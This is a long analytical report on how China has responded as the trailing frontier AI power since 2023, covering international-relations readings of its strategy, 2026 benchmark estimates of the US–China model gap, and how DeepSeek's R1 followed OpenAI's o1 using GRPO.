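# How China has responded as the trailing frontier AI power since 2023

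## China's position behind the leader, and three ways to read its response

Since 2023 the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have come from American companies, and their nearest competitors have come from China, which makes China the trailing power. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Observers disagree about whether China is settling for second place, building enough strength at home and through partners abroad that the United States cannot dominate it, or trying to take the lead.

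The disagreement matters for American policy because people who want the United States to pull far ahead usually have a theory of how China will respond. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that backed it, until its adversaries found it better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* reproduces the passage, and the physicist Max Tegmark quotes it in *The Hopium Wars* to oppose it. Anthropic made a related case in May 2026 in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, preferring a "commanding lead" for democracies to a world where China competes close to the frontier. According to the news site HODL FM, the company has in mind a lead of 12 to 24 months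 and expects this to make cooperation with China on AI safety more likely, since a clear gap would ease the competitive pressure.

Others expect nearly the reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, holds that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will act to disable a rival's project before it matures. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if an AI far beyond human ability could undermine nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project to build one as a threat to their existence, and might consider a limited attack on its infrastructure less dangerous than waiting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that fear of a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get one's way in every field indefinitely, could tempt foreign governments into preventive conflict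 even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

Seeking a commanding lead looks safer if Amodei is right, but if the second group is right, it makes the trailing country push harder or attack. Both sides may also be overestimating the benefits of getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage probably requires a very large lead, which is hard to establish in practice. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the belief that whoever gets there first wins permanently. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years.

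Wohlforth (1999) made a similar argument about American power in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, claiming that American dominance after the Cold War would be durable and peaceful. *Unrest Assured*, a later reply that doubts it would be peaceful, quotes the key step in his argument, that the distribution of capabilities "generates incentives for cooperation". Wohlforth's reasoning depended on a lead so wide that no state could close it for decades, and the American lead in AI is much smaller. China's conduct since 2023 is therefore evidence of how a country behaves when it is slightly behind, but only indirect evidence of how it would behave if it were far behind.

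### The technology and the actors

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write and program. The Chinese search company Baidu responded with Ernie Bot in March 2023, and the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba followed in April with Tongyi Qianwen, the start of the model family it now calls Qwen.

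Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of them come without the code and training data that the full term implies, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

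The frontier is the set of most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is one rough measure of the effort behind it. For 2025, Luong puts Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10^26 operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, about 3% as many. Chinese and American models are generally much closer in ability than in compute, partly because Chinese developers have worked hard to get more out of each operation.

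Part of that difference in compute comes from American policy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train frontier models, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers have worked around the limits with weaker chips that the rules allowed, but for frontier training they still rely largely on recent foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

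DeepSeek, founded by Liang Wenfeng, is the best known of these developers abroad. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of the company before early 2025, when its R1 model cut the value of American technology stocks by a trillion dollars. Alibaba has the largest family of open-weight models. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, since January 2025. Former engineers of the surveillance company SenseTime founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Gul contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms, so the leading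 Chinese developer may not stay ahead of the others for long.

Three government bodies matter most. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans such as AI Plus, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The commerce ministry handles export controls, and the foreign ministry handles diplomacy. The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping has authority over all three.

### What theorists mean by balancing

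The terms for how a weaker state responds to a stronger one come from international relations theory. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because no authority stands above states to protect them, they must look after their own security and so tend to balance, which means acting to keep any one state from dominating the rest. He separated internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own economic and military strength, from external balancing, in which it gathers allies or weakens the other side's alliance. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on proximity, offensive capability and apparent intentions as well as power.

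The alternative to balancing is bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger party. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, stressed that states may do this for gain as well as out of fear. Amodei's proposal, which offers shared benefits, relies on the motive of gain. In AI, the equivalent of bandwagoning is concession, which means accepting second place by either giving up the contest for the frontier or accepting the leader's terms.

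Internal balancing in AI would mean developing models, talent and computing power that do not depend on American goodwill. External balancing would mean building coalitions and institutions in which the United States does not set the rules. Past behavior suggests looking for internal balancing first. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over two centuries great powers mostly avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, argues that a lack of military counterweights does not prove that nobody is balancing, because second-rank states may be "leash-slipping", or building the capacity to act independently without confronting the leader. A country that quickly copies the leader's models and builds few formal alliances around AI could therefore be balancing in the usual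 way.

Robert Gilpin is the most useful theorist for reading China's response as a bid to overtake the leader. In *Stability and Change*, a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he assumes that states weigh costs and benefits, and that a state tries to change the international system when it expects a net gain. Later in the book, he describes how the leader's techniques spread to others, who can adopt the newest methods without paying for the research behind them. He thinks the leader can slow this spread but cannot stop it. This is a fair description of a fast follower in AI, a developer that reproduces an advance soon after it appears, usually at lower cost.

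These theories come from the study of armies, alliances and territory, and they apply only loosely to AI. An AI lead is one of several sources of power, and private companies produce it. A country could take that lead without wanting to change the international order, or it could try to change that order by other means.

### The case for each reading

Nobody can point to a moment when China accepted American terms on AI, so the case for concession rests on the other half of the definition, giving up the contest for the frontier. Arguments about that contest usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI powerful yet misleading, and argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. CSIS's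 *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* lists others who take a similar view: Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, the retired general Jack Shanahan with Kevin Frazier, and Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations. Spending seems to support this view. Luong cites estimates that four American companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, though another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion.

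The Chinese vocabulary also gives this reading some support. Luong explains that the phrase in Chinese documents often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. An official call to develop it may be much less ambitious than English readers assume.

Still, hardly any of these analysts think China has accepted defeat. Froman asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, a "different bet" that might turn out better than the American one. These views support a weak form of concession, in which China leaves the race to AGI to others because it doubts that the race decides much. Schmidt has put his name to both the claim that China prefers near-term uses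 and the claim that no superpower will tolerate a large disadvantage. The two claims are compatible as long as the disadvantage stays small, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that China's present calm means it accepts being behind.

Jin and colleagues give the most developed version of the balancing reading. They argue that when access to foreign chips and closed foreign models becomes uncertain, models that Chinese users can run and modify themselves become more valuable, so American pressure makes openness more attractive. To test this, they counted forks, which are copies of projects that developers make to work on, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was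 largest around export controls. This is an association, and it is small for any single project. They also found that both governments were already promoting open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, so American pressure can at most have strengthened an existing tendency in China.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that China, aware of its constraints, spreads cheap, near-frontier models to gain technological independence and economic benefits. China also pursues external balancing through diplomacy, and has founded its own international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the German broadcaster DW that China "rhetorically" presents itself as a multilateral and open leader, and that this message resonates more now that Washington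 talks of dominance. Singer was describing rhetoric, though, and a coalition also needs members who are willing to act.

OpenAI has put the third reading most bluntly, saying that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes the line and stages a debate about it between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". OpenAI gains from American alarm about China, so its claim is weak evidence by itself. But there is other evidence, starting with a 2017 state plan that aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Chan names Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to the general Chinese reserve about AGI. These exceptions matter because the two men run two of the country's most important AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese plans to reach human-level AI through machines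 that learn by acting in the physical world.

Luong's paper contains the best argument that China could overtake the United States without winning the American race. It describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers publish models, thousands of others adapt them, and the improvements feed into the next generation. In the second, factories and robots run small versions of these models and produce data that can't be collected from the internet, which makes the next models better at the same work. American export controls mainly affect the first loop, because they restrict the advanced chips used to train frontier models. They have little effect on the second, because small models can run on less advanced hardware. But the argument is weakest on the second loop, because CSIS finds it unclear that China spreads AI faster than the United States does, and Luong quotes a founder of Z.ai,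 Tang Jie, calling China's good data "fragmented and scattered". If China led the world in factory AI while its best general models stayed behind, it would have a large economic advantage, but it would not lead at the frontier unless those gains also improved its general models.

### What each reading predicts

The readings differ in what they lead one to expect, though not equally on every point.

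| | Concession | Balancing | Bid to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research aims | Applications of advances made elsewhere | A short lag and secure access | First to new capabilities, perhaps by a new route |
| Spending | Falls behind the leader's without alarm | Enough to keep up, much of it on self-reliance | Concentrated on the frontier, even at a loss |
| Openness | A matter of convenience | Wide release, to cut dependence and win users abroad | Wide release while behind, less once close |
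| Diplomacy | Joins arrangements that the leader designs | Builds its own institutions and coalitions | Seeks rules that leave room to pass the leader |
| Acceptance of limits | Accepts limits that fix its rank | Accepts limits that also bind the leader | Refuses or evades limits on its own best models |

Openness is the least useful evidence for choosing among the three readings, because all of them allow a trailing country to publish its model weights. Only a change in that practice near the frontier would tell them apart. Limits are the most useful evidence, because a country gives something up whether it accepts or refuses them. A government that agreed to stay a fixed distance behind would have given up on catching up, regardless of what its speeches promised, and no ordinary balancing motive would explain that choice. Spending would be a good guide if Chinese companies could buy all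 the chips they wanted, but they can't, so low spending may reflect how many chips are available to them.

### Profit and timing

Much of what Chinese companies do can be explained without the single national plan that all of this assumes. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, as Luong notes, which pushes prices down. A new company that publishes a popular model attracts engineers, investors and customers. An established one can give the model away and charge for cloud services and support, as Chan describes. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares, and its founders probably had reason to want that money whatever they thought about the balance of power. Government support also comes from many sources. CSIS estimates that 80 per cent of the competition for it takes place at the local level, where the goal is usually a local industry.

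The commercial explanation has limits too. Chinese governments subsidise electricity for data centres and the use of AI models, and successive five-year plans have promoted open-source technology, so the state partly creates the profits that companies pursue. Acts that only a government can perform, such as export rules, national programmes and treaties, are better evidence of national strategy than a company's decision to publish a model, which is weak evidence on its own. Cases where a company gives up money for a national purpose, by choice or because the state makes it, also deserve more weight.

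Timing is a harder problem, because a country that means to overtake the leader has to catch up first, and catching up looks just like balancing. In both cases the country copies the leader, trains engineers, secures its supplies and looks for partners. Its intentions would show only late, perhaps only once it was close enough to choose whether to overtake. On Gilpin's account, the intention might not exist until then, because a state challenges the leader when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The same government with the same ambitions would therefore balance while it was far behind and challenge the leader when the cost fell. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a study of how states respond to rising powers, gives particular attention to the value of delay in such situations. Waiting lets the leader learn more about its rival but also gives the rival time to grow.

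A country trying to overtake the leader may also look like one that has given up if it lacks enough chips. Luong leaves it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity. One way to test this is to see what China does when it can get more chips. The constraint has partly loosened once, when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. Chan reports that Beijing then limited imports of the chip to protect the domestic chip industry. A government rushing to reach the frontier would more likely have let its developers buy all they could. Limiting imports fits balancing better than either of the other readings, although a government planning to overtake over a longer period might have done the same.

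## How far Chinese models trail the American frontier

Estimates of the gap published during 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months, and from 3% to 18 points. They vary partly because the gap changed over the year and partly because people measured different things. The size of the gap affects how to interpret China's conduct, because a country that had conceded would presumably let the gap grow.

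### Scores, months and indexes

The best-known figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464. Under the standard chess formula, a difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer Claude about 56% of the time. The ratings measure users' preferences, which may not match what a model can do, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can raise their ratings partly by adapting their models to the site.

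Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, tracks how far Chinese models trail American ones on LiveBench, a set of questions with checkable answers that its maintainers keep replacing so that models can't learn them in advance. The group estimated the gap at 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

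The research organisation Epoch AI measures the lag in months, using an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract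 reasoning and mathematics. By this method, the newer GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The Commerce Department also runs the chip controls, so CAISI has a stake in the outcome, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

The figures of 4 and 18 points come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. According to the company, the current version averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Many of the tasks require a model to work alone for a long time. In one test, the model produces reports and spreadsheets from the thousands of files of a simulated business project. In another, it changes real open-source software and scores zero if it fails any essential check. The index is mainly in English and text-based, so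 Chinese models don't score higher for being better in Chinese.

### From 2023 to the autumn of 2026

| Date | American lead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | more than 300 points | Arena |
| February 2025 | 5 points | Arena |
| January 2026 | 4 points | Artificial Analysis, version 4 |
| March 2026 | 39 points | Arena |
| April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
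| July 2026 | 3 points | Artificial Analysis, version 4 |
| September 2026 | about 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| Late October 2026 | 12 points | Artificial Analysis, version 5 |
| November 2026 | 39 points | Arena |
| December 2026 | 18 points | Artificial Analysis, version 5 |

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). That was probably too high, given Epoch's maximum of 14 months. The Arena scores for May 2023 probably exaggerate the gap too. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. But the first Chinese model on Stanford's chart is ChatGLM-6B, a small model with about six billion parameters that was much weaker than the one Baidu then offered in Ernie Bot.

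DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and in February it came within five Arena points of the best American model. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. CAISI's tests in 2025 showed less dramatic progress. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found them behind American ones on both performance and cost. In November, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the American leaders.

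The gap looked smallest in the middle of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped LiveBench's ranking for coding agents in June. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it planned to make open-weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web page coding. Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". In September DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash brought Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap down to about 3%, the lowest it had recorded.

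Security tests suggest a lag of months rather than weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. A week after Kimi K3 came out, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how well models could turn 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These were only a few tests in one field, but they required long chains of correct steps, which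 is where Kimi K3 fell furthest short.

### Why the index gap grew from 4 points to 18

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index on October 27, dropping three older tests and adding harder ones in coding and scientific research. Tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the new score. The change widened the best open-weight model's gap to the leader from 3 points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58.

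*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, calculates that over the next six weeks the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65, and the best Chinese models, MiniMax's M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have 47. Faster American progress therefore added another six points to the gap. Together the two effects add up to more than the gap's increase since January, because the gap had shrunk by a point on the older tests before October. That one-point drop is the least certain of the three figures, since Artificial Analysis had already revised the index in June and September.

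The nine points shouldn't be dismissed as an accident of measurement. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests. But he defends the new ones because he thinks what matters now is whether a model can write complex software and work alone for long periods. If he is right, the wider gap existed before October and the older tests failed to detect it, which fits what the security testers found in July. The new tests would then be a better measure of how far Chinese models trail, without showing that the gap was growing.

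Only the later six points are evidence that the gap grew, and they cover a short period in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models. One strong Chinese release could reverse part of that growth. January's four-point gap also depended on timing. Early that month, before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model was nine points behind.

Chinese developers were also improving quickly below the top. MiniMax's M4 scored 47, up from 19 for its previous model, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 gained 10 points on its predecessor to reach 42. These gains hardly suggest that the developers have conceded, but their near-term expectations are modest. MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, promised that the next version would narrow the gap but not that it would beat Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*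 (2026).

On Arena, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 39 points in late November, the same as in March. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points in November and Kimi K3 had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index by a wide margin, was only 15 points above Kimi K3 on Arena, so voters would have chosen it over Kimi K3 about 52% of the time. Most requests that people type into a chatbot are probably too easy to show a difference between the two models.

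### How 3% and nine months can describe the same gap

A percentage depends on the scale behind it, and some of these scales have no natural zero. Epoch's index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Among the scores that Epoch AI gives for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, a difference of about 6%. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut this to less than 1% without changing anything about the models. Yet OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already scored 146.8. By the end of the year Qwen3-Max was thus more than eight months behind by one measure and 6% behind by the other. (The error ranges are wide enough that the true lag could be a good deal shorter.)

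LiveBench scores have a real zero, but percentage gaps between models on such tests shrink as the models approach full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On a set of abstract puzzles that the developers had not seen, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. An average over many easy tests and a few hard ones would show a small gap.

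Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, but what the lag means depends on how fast the leader is improving. The evaluator METR measures that speed with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a follower *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). METR has since written that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. As an illustration, suppose the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as before.

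When progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months. At the old pace, when the length of tasks models could handle doubled every seven months, a nine-month lag is about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.4. At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it is 2.5 doublings, or a factor of about 5.7. If the leader's models can handle tasks that take a person 20 hours, the follower's can handle tasks of about eight hours at the old pace but only about three and a half at the faster one. To stay at the old ratio, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 4.6 months.

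This calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the American curve with a fixed delay, which nobody has shown for long tasks. The doubling times are also uncertain. METR warned in January that its trend depended somewhat on which tasks it chose, and that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

The time represented by December's 18-point gap also depends on the pace of progress. The American leaders had gained 7 points in six weeks, and at that rate 18 points is less than four months of progress, which is shorter than Epoch's long-run average lag. The real lag is probably longer, because a burst of releases is a poor guide to the normal rate, but an 18-point gap alone doesn't imply a lag of nine months.

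### What the measures miss

All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. If an American company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a measured lag of six months is actually nine. The extra months matter little to a customer choosing between products, but more to a government worried about military uses or anyone asking who will build the next model first.

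Developers can also tune their models to tests they know. CAISI notes that DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it eight months behind. American developers face the same suspicion. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed.

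But tuning can't explain the whole gap on the new index. One of the largest differences was on a public test of autonomous scientific research, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. On the private software test, DeepSeek's model scored 28%, well below Claude Opus 5.5's 46% but slightly above the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). By December, MiniMax's M4 had reached 43% on the science test, up from less than 1% for its predecessor. The gain probably reflects both real progress and MiniMax learning what the test rewards.

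Until recently, a good reply to any American lead was that Chinese models cost less. In the spring DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. In July the average index task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. In December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task. Every leading Chinese model with available figures scored lower and cost more: $1.74 for M4, $3.68 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $5.08 for GLM-5.4. Chinese models still have low prices per token, the fragments of words that models read and write. M4's output costs $3.10 per million tokens, against a median of $10 for comparable models. But M4 used about twice the median number of tokens to complete the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, so its low token price saves customers less on a finished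 task.

AI's effect on the speed of the leaders' own research is the hardest thing to measure. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Between May and October, the daily work done by AI agents for each OpenAI researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, and a follower gets the same help later. 祁 thinks this speedup may explain why the gap is opening again, while American companies also make their models harder to learn from.

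The length of the lag matters a great deal. If the best Chinese models in December were four months behind, they could do roughly what Claude could do in August, when it led a quarter of Anthropic's development work. If they were nine months behind, they were closer to the Claude of February, which led almost none. Agents have changed working habits much more than output, though. OpenAI's active researchers each ran 1.68 times as many experiments in the autumn of 2026 as in 2025, a useful gain but far smaller than the growth in agents' working time. Experiments also need computing power, and the Americans have more of it. One estimate that 虎嗅网 cites puts OpenAI and Anthropic each at five times the computing power of ByteDance's main AI team by the end of 2026, and at more than 36 times DeepSeek's. If automated research does start to compound, Chinese developers could fall further behind without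 reducing their efforts, so a growing gap would be poor evidence that China had given up.

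## How Chinese developers follow the leaders' models

A lag of four to nine months is short for a technology so expensive to develop. Chinese developers can keep it that short partly because the leaders do the riskiest part of the work, finding out which ideas are worth the money. Fast following starts when an American company releases a model that can do something new. Its rivals then know it is possible, and they can work out roughly how from the company's papers, the product itself and the field's shared research. They rebuild the method, usually with fewer chips. Once one Chinese developer has succeeded and published its work, the others can adopt the method without repeating the search.

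The best documented case is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Both models are far weaker than what either company offers today, but DeepSeek described R1 in unusual detail, so outsiders can follow how it was developed.

### From o1 to R1

o1 writes out a long "chain of thought" before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this raised the share of problems solved on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 12% with the earlier GPT-4o to 74%. The announcement also gave away the general idea. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. o1's scores kept rising with more of this training, and also with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the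 raw chains of thought, and it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the chains. Three of its researchers talked about how o1 learns at a public event that October, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), again in general terms.

Competitors could still learn a lot from this, because a company with few chips mainly needs to know whether a big training run will succeed, and OpenAI had published a curve suggesting that this one would. DeepSeek also had a suitable algorithm already, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it seven months before o1 and used it to raise a small model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek was therefore only partly following OpenAI. It was already working on the same problem, and o1 probably gave it confidence that the approach would keep working at a much larger scale.

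*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. To train the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its base model V3 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without worked examples of good reasoning, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck and correct its own work. But R1-Zero was awkward to use because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers, including answers to ordinary writing tasks.

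### How the training works

Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell whether an answer was better than expected. An older algorithm called PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes up a great deal of memory and computing power. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. In a group of *G* answers, the advantage of answer *i* is

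*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean(*r_1*, …, *r_G*)) / std(*r_1*, …, *r_G*)

where *r_i* is the reward for that answer and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single step can change these probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

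DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If four are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If 15 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a developer has to find problems that the model solves only some of the time.

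GRPO's main advantage is that it uses less computing power and memory. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, but tuning also uses computing power. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO reduces the number of model-sized networks in memory from three to two. This could determine whether a company short of chips can run the experiment at all.

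The two companies reported these scores, with one attempt per question except on Codeforces:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1,673 | 2,029 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek ran their tests separately, and the programming ratings in particular may not be comparable. OpenAI's figures date from September, before the full version of o1 came out in December. R1 seems to have roughly matched o1 in mathematics, programming contests and general knowledge but stayed behind in science. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and improved little on V3 in software engineering, where checking an answer takes so long that large-scale reinforcement learning was impractical.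 OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, the month before R1 came out.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

R1's low cost started with its base model, V3. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model in which many smaller networks, called experts, replace one large network in most layers. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that a component called a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, while other, shared experts process every token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about one in 18, for any given token.

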